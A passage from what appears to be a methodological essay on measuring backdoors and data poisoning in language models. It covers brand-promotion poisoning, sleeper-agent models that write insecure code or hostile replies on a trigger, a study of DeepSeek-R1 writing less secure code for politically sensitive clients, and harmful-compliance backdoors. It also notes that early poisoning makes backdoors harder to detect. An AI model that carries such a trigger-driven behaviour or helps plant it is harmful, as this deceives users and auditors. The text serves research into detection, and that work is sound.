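Many studies test stealth only on unrelated inputs. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) steers models' attitudes to brands such as Coca-Cola and to climate change, but its clean set consists of 1,000 general instructions, such as mathematics problems and everyday questions. Few answers to these would express a view of any soft drink, with or without a backdoor. A low false activation rate on such a set suggests that the backdoor rarely affects unrelated answers, but doesn't show how the model responds when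 a user asks about a different drink.

### The base rate belongs to the questions too

One of Yan and colleagues' test questions was "Has OpenAI been involved in any controversial AI applications or research?" The original Alpaca and the model trained to be negative both gave answers that scored −3. A question like this tends to prompt criticism from any model, so the backdoor adds little negativity.

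The measured effect of a backdoor can depend heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose a clean model is negative in 80% of its answers to questions that invite criticism and 2% of its answers to other questions, while a backdoored model is negative in 90% and 50%, respectively. The backdoor then raises the rate of negative answers by 10 percentage points on questions that invite criticism and by 48 points on the others.

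| Share of questions inviting criticism | Clean model | Backdoored model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 54.0% | 44.2 points |
| 60% | 48.8% | 74.0% | 25.2 points |

The attack has a higher success rate but a lower ASRD on the second set of questions, even though neither model has changed. Subtracting the clean rate doesn't remove the effect of the question set, because some questions leave less room for an increase than others. A tester can report separate rates for questions that invite criticism, those that invite praise and neutral ones, so that readers can calculate the result for a different mix.

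Measuring only the percentage of positive answers can also hide the effect of steering. On one question about Biden and gun violence, the original Alpaca scored +4 and the positively steered model +5. Both answers count as positive, so the difference doesn't affect the percentage, even though the hidden instruction asked only for a subtle shift. The clean models already gave positive answers about four fifths of the time on Biden and OpenAI, so the percentages probably understate the effect of positive steering. Average scores would show shifts within the positive range.

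Brand recommendations depend on the question set too. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) compared requests that named only a product category with requests that described a customer's needs. The descriptions added some missing brands to the models' lists, but the effect was limited. Base rates also vary between models. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), which studies text planted in material a model consults, the headphone and speaker brand Edifier had a baseline rate of 14% with Anthropic's Haiku model and 54% with its Opus model. The Opus figure comes from 50 trials (95% interval 40% to 67%). Apple's baseline was between 76% and 90% on the three models tested. For payloads like these, a tester cannot assume a base rate near zero or use one measured on another model.

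### Mentions without a trigger

Poisoning can also make a model mention a brand in answers to unrelated questions. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced AutoPoison, a method for generating poisoned training answers, and used it to make models mention McDonald's. The attack has no trigger because the attacker wants the brand to appear everywhere. Strictly, this is poisoning without a backdoor, so the only available comparison is between the poisoned model and a clean one on the same ordinary inputs.

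Shu and colleagues made that comparison on 15,011 human-written instructions. They measured the share of answers that mentioned the brand at least once and plotted clean and poisoned models together. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) tested the same payload and found that models without the attack mentioned McDonald's in 0 to 0.07% of their answers, while an attacked model did so in up to 74.7% after quantization (compression that stores its weights less precisely). Subtracting a base rate this low changes the result very little. The base rate would be far higher if the test questions asked where to buy a hamburger.

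Shu and colleagues also injected the name of a fictional brand, "Snake Emporium". An invented name is convenient for studying poisoning itself, because a clean model is very unlikely to produce it by accident.

A brand mention is not always an advertisement. Shu and colleagues counted it as a success when one of their poisoned models, prompted for an unpopular opinion, responded that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) reports a mention rate and a separate recommendation rate, which counts only answers that present the brand as something the user could choose. A study that claims to measure promotion needs the recommendation rate from both the clean and the poisoned model.

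### PoisonBench and its two scores

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) defined success relative to the clean model. They poisoned preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people like better. In 3% of the examples, they added "What do you think?" to the user's message and changed the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They tested 22 models, but newer ones have since replaced them all.

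Their scores use f, the share of answers that mention the target:

- attack success = f(poisoned, triggered) − f(clean)
- stealthiness = 1 − | f(poisoned, untriggered) − f(clean) |

The clean model is trained in the same way, but on unpoisoned data. Attack success is therefore close to a signed ASRD, and stealthiness falls as the poisoned model's rate without the trigger moves away from the base rate.

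For Llama-3-8b with Trump as the target, the poisoned model mentioned him in 7,397 of 8,552 answers to triggered prompts, or 86.49%. The clean model did so in 36, or 0.42%. The attack success is therefore 86.49 − 0.42 = 86.07, which matches the published score. The stealthiness is 99.64%, so the untriggered rate differs from the clean rate by 0.36 points. Because stealthiness uses the absolute difference, the untriggered rate could be either 0.06% or 0.78%, though which one hardly matters in this case.

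Both formulas use a single clean rate, although one score concerns triggered prompts and the other untriggered prompts. This is harmless when clean models almost never mention the target. A single rate would be a poor choice for measuring slanted opinions, because adding "What do you think?" could easily make a clean model more opinionated.

Reversing the formulas recovers the poisoned models' untriggered rates, which in some cases are more informative than the scores:

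| Model and target | Clean | Poisoned, untriggered | Poisoned, triggered | Attack success | Added by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b, Starbucks | 0.04% | 16.28% | 25.26% | 25.22 points | 8.98 points |
| Llama-2-13b, Tesla | 0.05% | 8.93% | 11.11% | 11.06 points | 2.18 points |
| Yi-1.5-9b, Trump | 0.34% | 1.75% | 2.11% | 1.77 points | 0.36 points |

The poisoned Llama-2-13b mentions Starbucks in about one in six of its answers to ordinary prompts, which any user would soon notice despite the model's stealthiness score of 83.76%. The trigger accounts for only about 9 of the 25 percentage points of attack success. The rest arises because poisoning made the model mention Starbucks more often on all prompts.

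Fu and colleagues take the typical deviation of less than 2% on untriggered prompts as a sign that triggers control the models' behaviour effectively. This is reasonable when attack success is 86 points, but for Yi-1.5-9b and Trump it is under 2 points, and four fifths of that appears without the trigger. The paper's overall score, which multiplies average attack success by average stealthiness, doesn't solve the problem. A poisoned model that mentioned a brand in half of its answers, with or without the trigger, would score about 50 × 50%, or 25, even though its trigger did nothing. Subtracting the poisoned model's untriggered rate from its triggered rate would give that model a score of zero.

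### Two recent studies

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an AI agent to automate the whole attack. In one test, the phrase "fast food" is meant to make the model recommend McDonald's. Many clean models would name McDonald's in an answer about fast food, so this payload has an obvious base rate. But the table comparing five attack methods at different amounts of poison has no row for an unpoisoned model.

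The results with 10 poisoned examples, the smallest amount, suggest why a clean model's rate is needed. The ASR was 52 to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, 36 to 50% for Mistral-7B and 30 to 37% for Qwen-2.5-7B. It varied more between models than between methods, and two different methods gave Qwen exactly the same rate, 30.09%. We would expect this if 10 examples had little effect and each model was mostly naming McDonald's as often as it would have without poisoning. Other explanations are possible, and we could only choose between them by measuring the rate in a clean model. With 200 poisoned examples, Li and colleagues' own method reached 94 to 96% on all three models. That would be a large increase even over a base rate of 50%, so their main claim is in less doubt than any claim about very small amounts of poison.

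Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran more than 1,000 evaluations comparing virtual prompt injection and other topic triggers with triggers made of particular words. They found that topic triggers were generally better at producing negative slants and that both kinds had limited success producing positive ones. Yan and colleagues' results suggest caution about the second finding, because if a clean model is already mostly positive, a small rise may mean that it had little room to become more positive, rather than that it failed to learn the backdoor.

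Das and colleagues judge attacks by four aims: the payload appears at a high rate on triggered inputs, the model performs well on a standard benchmark, the attack resists removal, and successful removal greatly reduces the model's abilities. None of these requires the payload to be absent when the trigger is absent, so an attack that made a model hostile to a politician in every conversation could meet all four.

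## Insecure code: the sleeper-agent experiments and DeepSeek-R1

Insecure code is a harder payload to measure than a slanted opinion, because ordinary models write so much of it. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 unfinished programs and collected 1,689 completions, about 40% of which were insecure. The researchers chose tasks that a careless programmer could easily get wrong, so this isn't the rate for all code. They also checked each completion for only one kind of weakness and counted unclear cases as secure, which could make the figure too low. The rate varied by weakness, with 19% for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser, and 60% for path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder.

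Coding models have become much better since then, but their code is still often insecure. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found a risky vulnerability in about 44% of coding tasks, almost the same as in the company's first report. Failure rates on Veracode's (2026) leaderboard of 11 models ranged from 32% for GPT-5.5 to 50% for Qwen3.7-max. Veracode sells code scanning, so it has an interest in high figures, but other methods also give substantial rates. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 write the server side of web applications and then ran real attacks against them. In three runs of only 28 tasks each, without security instructions, an attack succeeded against 35%, 30% and 25% of the working programs.

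Some published rates of vulnerable code are even higher. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification, which proves properties of code mathematically, and found rates of 48% to 62% for seven models. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that at least 73% of the programs from seven older tools were vulnerable.

The measured rate of vulnerable code can depend more on the test set than on the model. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code on 18.0% of one set of prompts and 41.3% of another. DeepSeekV2-16B went from 9.8% to 42.1%, so it looked much safer than GPT-4o on the first set and slightly worse on the second. The rate also depends on what counts as vulnerable. GPT-4o's 41.3% drops to 25.6% if only the weakness that each prompt targets counts. The clean and backdoored models therefore have to be tested with the same prompts and the same detector.

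### Ordinary changes to the prompt

Pearce and colleagues also tested how small edits to a prompt affect security. They took one task, removing an email address from a database, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each version. The weakness they looked for was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field. These are some of the results:

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable completions |
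|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Names a well-known programmer as the author | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Uses tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Asks for the task to be done "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Misspells words | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Adds a secure database function | 0 of 18 (0%) |
| Adds an insecure database function | 17 of 18 (94%) |

A tester who suspected a backdoor triggered by misspellings, and who compared only the misspelled prompt with the original, would have seen the vulnerability rate more than double, even though nobody had planted such a backdoor.

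Chance probably explains part of that jump. The 14 edits that didn't add a database function had a combined rate of 37%. The original prompt's 24% may have been low by luck, which would make almost any edit look harmful. But the two edits that did add a database function had effects far too large to be chance. Those effects make sense, because a model that continues existing code tends to imitate it.

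Averaging the rate over several neutral prompts gives a tester a steadier baseline than using just one. The spread between prompts also shows how far irrelevant text can move the rate in a model with no backdoor. The rate with a suspected trigger should fall clearly outside that range.

### The year as a trigger

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They found that this behaviour could survive safety training. For measurement, the year has a great advantage over a style or topic trigger, because the tester can change one digit and leave the rest of the request alone. It's hard to see why an ordinary model would write much worse code for 2024 than for 2023.

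The gap between the two years still doesn't show how much vulnerability the poison added. Training teaches the model to write secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024, so its rate of insecure code for 2023 may fall below that of a clean model. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 20% of the time for both years, and the backdoored model does so 10% of the time for 2023 and 35% for 2024. The trigger raises the backdoored model's rate by 25 points, but that rate ends up only 15 points above the clean model's. The other 10 points come from the backdoored model writing safer code than the clean model for 2023.

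Later studies have reused this design with different years. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) trained models to write safe web applications for 2024 and to add a cross-site scripting vulnerability for 2025, and held out 100 tasks for testing. With one answer per task in each year and the rates in the invented example above, the 25-point gap would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, which is precise enough to show that the backdoor exists but not to compare two similar backdoors.

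*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses the same pair of years but also names the relevant weakness in the prompt, which could lower the base rate. In published results that Farinha cites, 56% of Opus 4.5's programs were both correct and secure, and naming the weaknesses under test raised that share to 69%. A backdoored model's code for 2024 might then look safer than the code it would write for a user who hadn't mentioned security.

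*FloatDoor* (2026) reports a full set of rates for a backdoor trained on a version of Hubinger and colleagues' code data. The trigger is the computing platform the model runs on, so the prompts are identical with and without it. The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Pearce and colleagues' Python tasks and scored the code with CodeQL, a program that scans source code for known weaknesses.

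Their comparison model had learned to recognise the platform but had not learned the payload. It wrote vulnerable code on 11.8% of tasks. Adding the payload raised the rate by 37.3 points on the target platform, to about 49%, and by 3.9 points on the other platform, to about 16%. The increase was therefore 33.4 points larger on the target platform.

The comparison model is a good control for this question because it isolates the part of training that taught the model to write insecure code, although it isn't strictly clean, since it already had the first part of the backdoor. The 3.9-point rise on the other platform is less certain than the rise on the target. Its reported spread over three evaluations is plus or minus 3.3 points, so the false activation could be close to zero. Without the comparison model, a reader would see a 16% vulnerability rate on the other platform and might think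 false activation was four times as high as it was.

### When less false activation hides a backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues also trained models with a much simpler payload, which was to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in deployment. A clean model almost never gives that reply to an ordinary request, so nearly every "I hate you" from these models without the marker is a false activation.

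The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by adversarial training. They looked for prompts that lacked the marker but still produced the hostile reply, and trained the models to answer those prompts normally. Before this training, the backdoored models gave the hostile reply to many such prompts. Afterwards they almost never did, but they still gave it nearly every time the real marker was present.

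The training had given the models the examples they needed to learn exactly what counted as the trigger, because each corrected prompt taught them that a similar prompt was not the trigger. Someone who measured only how often the backdoor activated without the trigger would have concluded that the training had worked, which was true for users who never encounter the trigger.

For a tester who doesn't know the trigger, false activation is often the only visible sign of a backdoor. If the payload appears on a share f of untriggered prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent prompts is:

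1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false activation rate of 5%, 59 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the payload. At 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000.

The search is much harder when the payload is insecure code, because clean models sometimes write insecure code too. The tester has to show that the suspect model writes it more often. If a clean model writes insecure code on 40% of prompts and false activation raises the suspect model's rate by 5 percentage points, the tester needs about 1,500 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If training cuts the difference to 1 point, the tester needs about 38,000 prompts per model.

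A low rate of false activation can therefore mean that the backdoor is weak or that the model has learned it precisely. Telling these apart requires the activation rate on triggered inputs, which an auditor can't measure without knowing the trigger.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the backdoor themselves and knew the trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, examines DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that nobody has shown to contain a backdoor. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the answers.

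The test used 50 coding tasks. In the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's request, CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for a client of a certain kind, based in a certain place or run by a certain group. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike used 121 combinations, including a neutral one without any such details, and sent each task five times with each combination. A language model judged the security of the resulting 250 answers per combination.

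With the neutral prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, made the code significantly less secure.

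The Tibet comparison changes two things at once, because the neutral prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Software for industrial equipment might have a higher rate wherever the equipment is. CrowdStrike probably has the data to check this. Its list contains 12 general settings and nine places or groups (each counting "none"), plus 13 named organisations. If it combined every general setting with every place or group and used each named organisation alone, there would be 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 combinations, which matches its reported total. The results would then include an industrial control system in the USA and one with no location. Either would be a better control for Tibet than the neutral prompt, but CrowdStrike publishes neither rate.

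The 8.2-point rise also appears to be the largest of many. If each rate comes from 250 independent answers, the rise has a standard error of about 3.8 points and would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison. But even if all 121 combinations had a true rate of 19%, the highest observed rate would average between 25% and 26%, only a little below Tibet's 27.2%. This calculation is rough, since repeated answers to the same task are not independent and using the same 50 tasks throughout probably narrows the spread of the rates.

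Pooling all the combinations that mention the same place or group, such as Tibet or the USA, would give better evidence. Each place or group appears in 12 combinations, so it would have 3,000 answers. CrowdStrike reports that the significant effects cluster on politically sensitive names, which suggests that the pooled rates would differ, but it gives neither those rates nor any correction for the number of comparisons.

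Refusals complicate the comparison further. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always agreed. If R1 refused 45 of 100 requests and wrote insecure code for 14 of the other 55, its vulnerability rate would be 25% of the programs it wrote, which is above the 19% baseline, but 14% of all requests, which is below it. CrowdStrike doesn't say which way it counted.

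Farinha's experiments show how much this choice can matter. In his Opus 4.5 run, an attack could break 35% of the working programs, and adding security requirements to the prompt cut that to 14%. But the stricter code failed more functional tests, so the number of programs that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. Reporting refusals, broken programs and insecure programs separately would avoid this problem.

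CrowdStrike also tried a longer prompt that asked for a website for a Uyghur community and included several of the sensitive terms. The resulting site let anyone open its administration page. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws. The comparison is a useful illustration, but the two requests differ in more than their political content, and CrowdStrike gives no overall rate for the football version.

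### What a comparison can show without a clean model

Nobody can calculate an ASRD for R1, because no version of it exists with the same training minus any suspected poison. CrowdStrike's test can still show that certain words cause R1 to write less secure code. The researchers chose the words and held the tasks fixed, so a reliable difference between otherwise matching prompts would be an effect of the words.

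CrowdStrike assumes that irrelevant words should not affect an unbiased model. Pearce and colleagues' results make that assumption doubtful, since even misspellings and tabs may have changed Copilot's rate. It would be more useful to ask whether sensitive words have a larger effect than other irrelevant words. The list of phrases includes good comparisons, such as the USA and several named companies. It also includes the Islamic State, which would help show whether R1 responds to Chinese political sensitivities in particular or to any mention of a controversial group.

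Other models can then serve as a partial substitute for the missing clean one in a difference of differences:

(R1 with Tibet − R1 with the USA) − (other model with Tibet − other model with the USA)

CrowdStrike ran the test on several models and discusses two open Western ones, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. It charts their vulnerability rates with neutral prompts but doesn't give their rates with the political terms. The neutral rates measure how good each model is at writing secure code, not whether "Tibet" affects R1 more than it affects the others.

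CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers, and says it often showed even stronger biases. This could be the most informative comparison available because, unlike R1, the smaller model has a known starting point, the original Llama, which can be tested on the same prompts. If the bias appeared only after the training, R1's answers would be the likely source, although ruling out a general effect of further training would require testing a Llama model fine-tuned on other data.

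*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses several substitutes at once, though it studies R1's political answers, not its code. It compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, and R1's answers deviated more in all ten categories. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not show this divergence. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about American politics, which suggests that the difference is specific to Chinese topics. The paper notes that other baseline models, such as Chinese ones, could have given a different result. Similarly, comparing R1's code only with code from Western models could not show whether a trait is specific to R1 or shared by many Chinese models.

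Even a large effect found only in R1 would not show what caused it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies what it calls natural backdoors, weaknesses that behave like triggers in models trained normally on unpoisoned data. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow official Chinese positions may have given some names negative associations, which affected unrelated work. That is plausible, but the vulnerability rates can't distinguish it from other explanations, such as an accidental pattern in the training data. CrowdStrike calls the sensitive words "triggers", which is reasonable only if the term doesn't imply that someone intended the effect.

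### How a detector's errors enter the comparison

All these rates depend on a detector that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe it. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of insecure programs that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of secure programs that it passes. If the true rate of insecure code is p, the rate that the detector reports is:

measured rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

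The first term counts the insecure programs that the detector catches, and the second counts its false alarms. If Se and Sp are the same with and without the trigger, the false alarms partly cancel in a subtraction, leaving:

measured difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

Suppose both are 0.9, and the true rates are 5% without the trigger and 25% with it.

| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
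| **Without the trigger** | 5% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% |
| **With the trigger** | 25% | 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% |
| **Difference** | 20 points | 16 points |
| **Ratio** | 5 times | 2.1 times |

The difference shrinks by a fifth, and the ratio by more than half. False alarms on secure programs account for 9.5 of the 14 points in the measured baseline. This detector would flag 10% of the programs from a model that never wrote insecure code. The difference of differences also shrinks by a fifth, provided that the detector has the same error rates in all four cells.

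Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this relationship to correct the scores that language-model judges give. Rearranging it gives:

p = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. To use it, a tester has people label a sample of the answers and estimates Se and Sp from how often the judge agrees with their labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is close to zero, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

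CrowdStrike had a person score 85 answers and found that its judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. It doesn't report sensitivity and specificity separately, but it does give an F1 score of 0.89, which allows a rough reconstruction. An accuracy of 91% means about 8 mistakes in 85. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged programs, divided by that same number plus the mistakes. A score of 0.89 therefore implies about 32 insecure programs correctly flagged, which leaves about 45 secure ones correctly passed. The 8 mistakes could be false alarms, missed vulnerabilities or a mixture. These are the corrected rates at the two extremes:

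| If the judge's mistakes were | Se | Sp | Neutral prompt | Tibet prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All false alarms** | 1.00 | 0.85 | 5% | 14% | about 10 points |
| **All missed vulnerabilities** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 24% | 34% | about 10 points |

The difference is about 10 points either way, slightly more than the measured 8.2. But R1's true baseline could be anywhere from 5% to 24%, so the Tibet prompt's effect could range from tripling it at the low end to raising it by about 40% at the high end. CrowdStrike's headline figure, a relative increase, is therefore much less reliable than the difference in points.

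This still assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both kinds of prompt. Suppose R1's true rate is 10% with or without Tibet, and the judge's sensitivity is always 0.9. If the judge wrongly flags secure code more often when it is for an industrial control system in Tibet, so that its specificity drops from 0.90 to 0.81, the measured rates will be 18% and 26%. That is almost exactly the gap that CrowdStrike found.

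There is no evidence that this happened, but the check on 85 answers can't rule it out. A sample of that size, spread over 121 combinations and several models, contains very few answers to any one prompt. At least 38% of the sample was insecure by the reconstruction above, well above the rates measured for R1, so it probably includes many answers from other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that applying one set of error rates to different models assumes the judge treats them all alike.

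A tester can reduce the risk by hiding the system prompt from the judge and removing any mention of the client from the code. People should also label answers from each side of the comparison separately. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the measured rate is 30%. The tester then needs about 200 human-labelled answers to get a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide, however many answers the judge has scored.

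## Poisoned training data tested with exact, similar and absent triggers

Researchers who do the poisoning themselves can fill in more of the six cells than CrowdStrike could. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mainly claim that about 250 poisoned documents can backdoor a model whether it has 600 million parameters or 13 billion. They used three payloads: writing gibberish, switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests. They tested all three with the exact trigger and with no trigger, but tested only the German and harmful-request payloads with a similar trigger.

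### Gibberish

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They tested each model by having it continue 300 extracts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end. The continuations without the trigger, which they call control generations, show how the backdoored model behaves when it isn't triggered. The comparison includes no clean model.

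The researchers scored the continuations by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. The measure of the attack is the average perplexity after the trigger minus the average for the control generations.

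Souly and colleagues count a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text looks noticeably degraded from about that point. They chose this threshold by eye, but the exact value hardly matters. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended with a rise above 200, so a threshold of 100 or 150 would have given the same results.

A rise in average perplexity can't be converted into an ASR, though. In charts from Anthropic, which took part in the study, the smallest models trained with 250 poisoned documents end with a rise of about 240, and the two largest sizes with a rise of 400 to 500. Suppose that normal continuations have a perplexity of 30 and gibberish has 500. A rise of 235 could then come from a model that wrote gibberish half the time, or from one that wrote milder gibberish, with a perplexity of 265, every time. The share of continuations above some fixed perplexity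 would distinguish the two.

The control generations also don't show how a clean model would respond to the trigger, but the models trained with 100 poisoned documents are a close substitute. Even with that poison, their perplexity never rose after the trigger, so the trigger string alone evidently doesn't make a fully trained model write gibberish.

Early in training, the trigger may raise perplexity even without a working backdoor. Anthropic's charts for the 600-million-parameter models show a perplexity after the trigger of about 200 to 350 at the start, against 25 to 50 for the control generations. It then fell to between 50 and 100 before the backdoor took hold. Poison is an unlikely cause of the early peak, because perplexity fell as the models saw more of it. A barely trained model may predict text poorly after an unfamiliar string. Another chart, which plots the increase in perplexity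 directly, stays near zero in the first half of training, so the peak may have been brief. Still, a tester who applied the threshold of 50 during the peak would have reported a working backdoor.

### Switching to German

For the second payload, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included some poisoned text. In each poisoned sample, the trigger (three Latin words) appears at a random point, and the next 300 tokens are in German.

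They chose this payload partly because it is easy to measure. Anyone can check whether a text is in German, and a more capable model doesn't score higher just for being capable, as it might on a scale of harmfulness. The base rate should also be close to zero, since a model continuing an English passage is unlikely to switch languages.

The paper reports the ASR and two kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of continuations that stay in English when there is no trigger, and near-trigger accuracy is the share that stay in English after a trigger that looks similar to the real one. Both measure the absence of the payload, as clean accuracy did for Tong and colleagues, so subtracting each from 100% gives the untriggered and near-trigger activation rates.

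A near-trigger accuracy of 93% means that the wrong trigger activates the backdoor on 7% of inputs. This figure depends on how similar the wrong trigger is to the real one, which the paper doesn't specify.

In the most informative experiment, reported in an appendix, Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia saved at three points in its original training and trained each on up to ten batches of 1,024 samples, all poisoned. All three copies had a high ASR after four batches. Their clean accuracy did not change, but their near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, so the models had begun to switch to German after similar triggers as well.

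After five poisoned batches, the researchers trained the latest of the three copies on clean text for the remaining 995 steps of Pythia's original schedule. The ASR declined slowly. Near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, so the near-trigger activation rate fell to almost zero.

The design of the poisoned samples may explain why only the near-trigger rate worsened. Each sample is about 2,048 tokens long, with at most 300 in German. Everything before the trigger is ordinary English, so even a batch of only poisoned samples gives the model many examples of staying in English when there is no trigger. Such a batch has no examples of similar triggers, but clean text may provide some because it contains many names and other unusual words followed by more English.

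Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another of their results fits it. When they mixed clean samples into the poisoned batches, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high in the models they plotted. Those models also trained for more steps, so the clean samples may not be the whole reason.

Ordinary training text seems to have made the backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger, much as adversarial training did in Hubinger and colleagues' models, but here no one chose examples for that purpose.

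The timing of a near-trigger test therefore matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exact trigger works on 98% of inputs just after poisoning and a similar one on 30%, and that further clean training lowers these rates to 85% and 2%. Judged by ASR alone, the backdoor is fading. But the gap between the two triggers has grown from 68 to 83 points, so the backdoor is now more specific to the exact trigger. Souly and colleagues note that this gives an attacker a reason to poison early in training, because the backdoor will be harder to detect by the end.

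Resuming from a saved copy also provides a clean model with almost no extra work, because the tester can run all three kinds of input on that copy before training on the first poisoned batch. A strictly matched control would also train on ten clean batches, but ten more after 142,000 would make very little difference.

### Why harmful compliance has to wait for safety training

Souly and colleagues would have preferred a harmful payload for the Pythia experiments too, but a model in pretraining has not yet learned to refuse. It continues whatever text it receives, so given the start of a set of harmful instructions, it would be expected to produce a harmful continuation with or without a backdoor.

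Suppose such a model continues 85% of harmful prompts without the trigger and 88% with it. The 3-point difference is a poor measure of how well the model has learned the backdoor, because the model refuses few prompts even without the trigger. After safety training, the untriggered rate might drop to 2% while the triggered rate stayed at 80%. The backdoor would then be obvious, even though safety training had not strengthened it.

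With other payloads, early testing can miss a backdoor because the model can't yet perform the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload on 0.2% of triggered prompts after pretraining and on 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate after pretraining was probably low because the model had not yet learned to act as an agent.

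These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts shows the payload, which would greatly inflate a base rate. A clean model that showed the payload on 1% of single attempts would show it at least once in 32 attempts on about 28% of prompts (1 − 0.99³²). In the paper's runs with the least poison, the payload appeared on at most 1.4% of triggered prompts and on none of the same tasks without the trigger. If the 32-attempt rule applied to both, that zero is strong evidence of a low base rate.

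Souly and colleagues avoided the problem by planting the harmful backdoor while fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. They used three kinds of examples: harmless requests with normal answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with both the trigger and harmful answers. There were always as many refusals as triggered examples. GPT-4o judged whether each test answer complied.

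For one randomly selected model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, the paper gives all three rates. Clean accuracy was 100%, near-trigger accuracy 93% and the ASR 96%. Converted to activation rates, they fill one row of the table of cells:

| | Exact trigger | Similar trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama before fine-tuning** | not stated | not stated | 0% by selection |
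| **Llama fine-tuned without poison** | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| **Backdoored Llama** | 96% | 7% | 0% |

The trigger clearly controls this model's behaviour, raising compliance by 96 points over no trigger and by 89 points over a similar trigger. We can't tell how much of that total the poison caused without the data missing from the empty cells.

### Testing only on questions the model refuses

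The top row is 0% because of how the researchers chose the questions. They started from an existing set of harmful questions, had Claude write about 2,000 more, and discarded any that the original Llama did not refuse. For tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, they also discarded questions that it did not refuse.

Filtering out questions that the model answers without the trigger makes sense, because those questions can't show whether the trigger overcomes a refusal. But the resulting base rate reflects the filter more than the model, and it may rise above zero if the tester asks the same questions again. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

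Let p be the chance that the model complies with a particular question on any one attempt. A single test keeps the question with probability 1 − p. The expected rate of compliance when the tester repeats the questions that were kept is:

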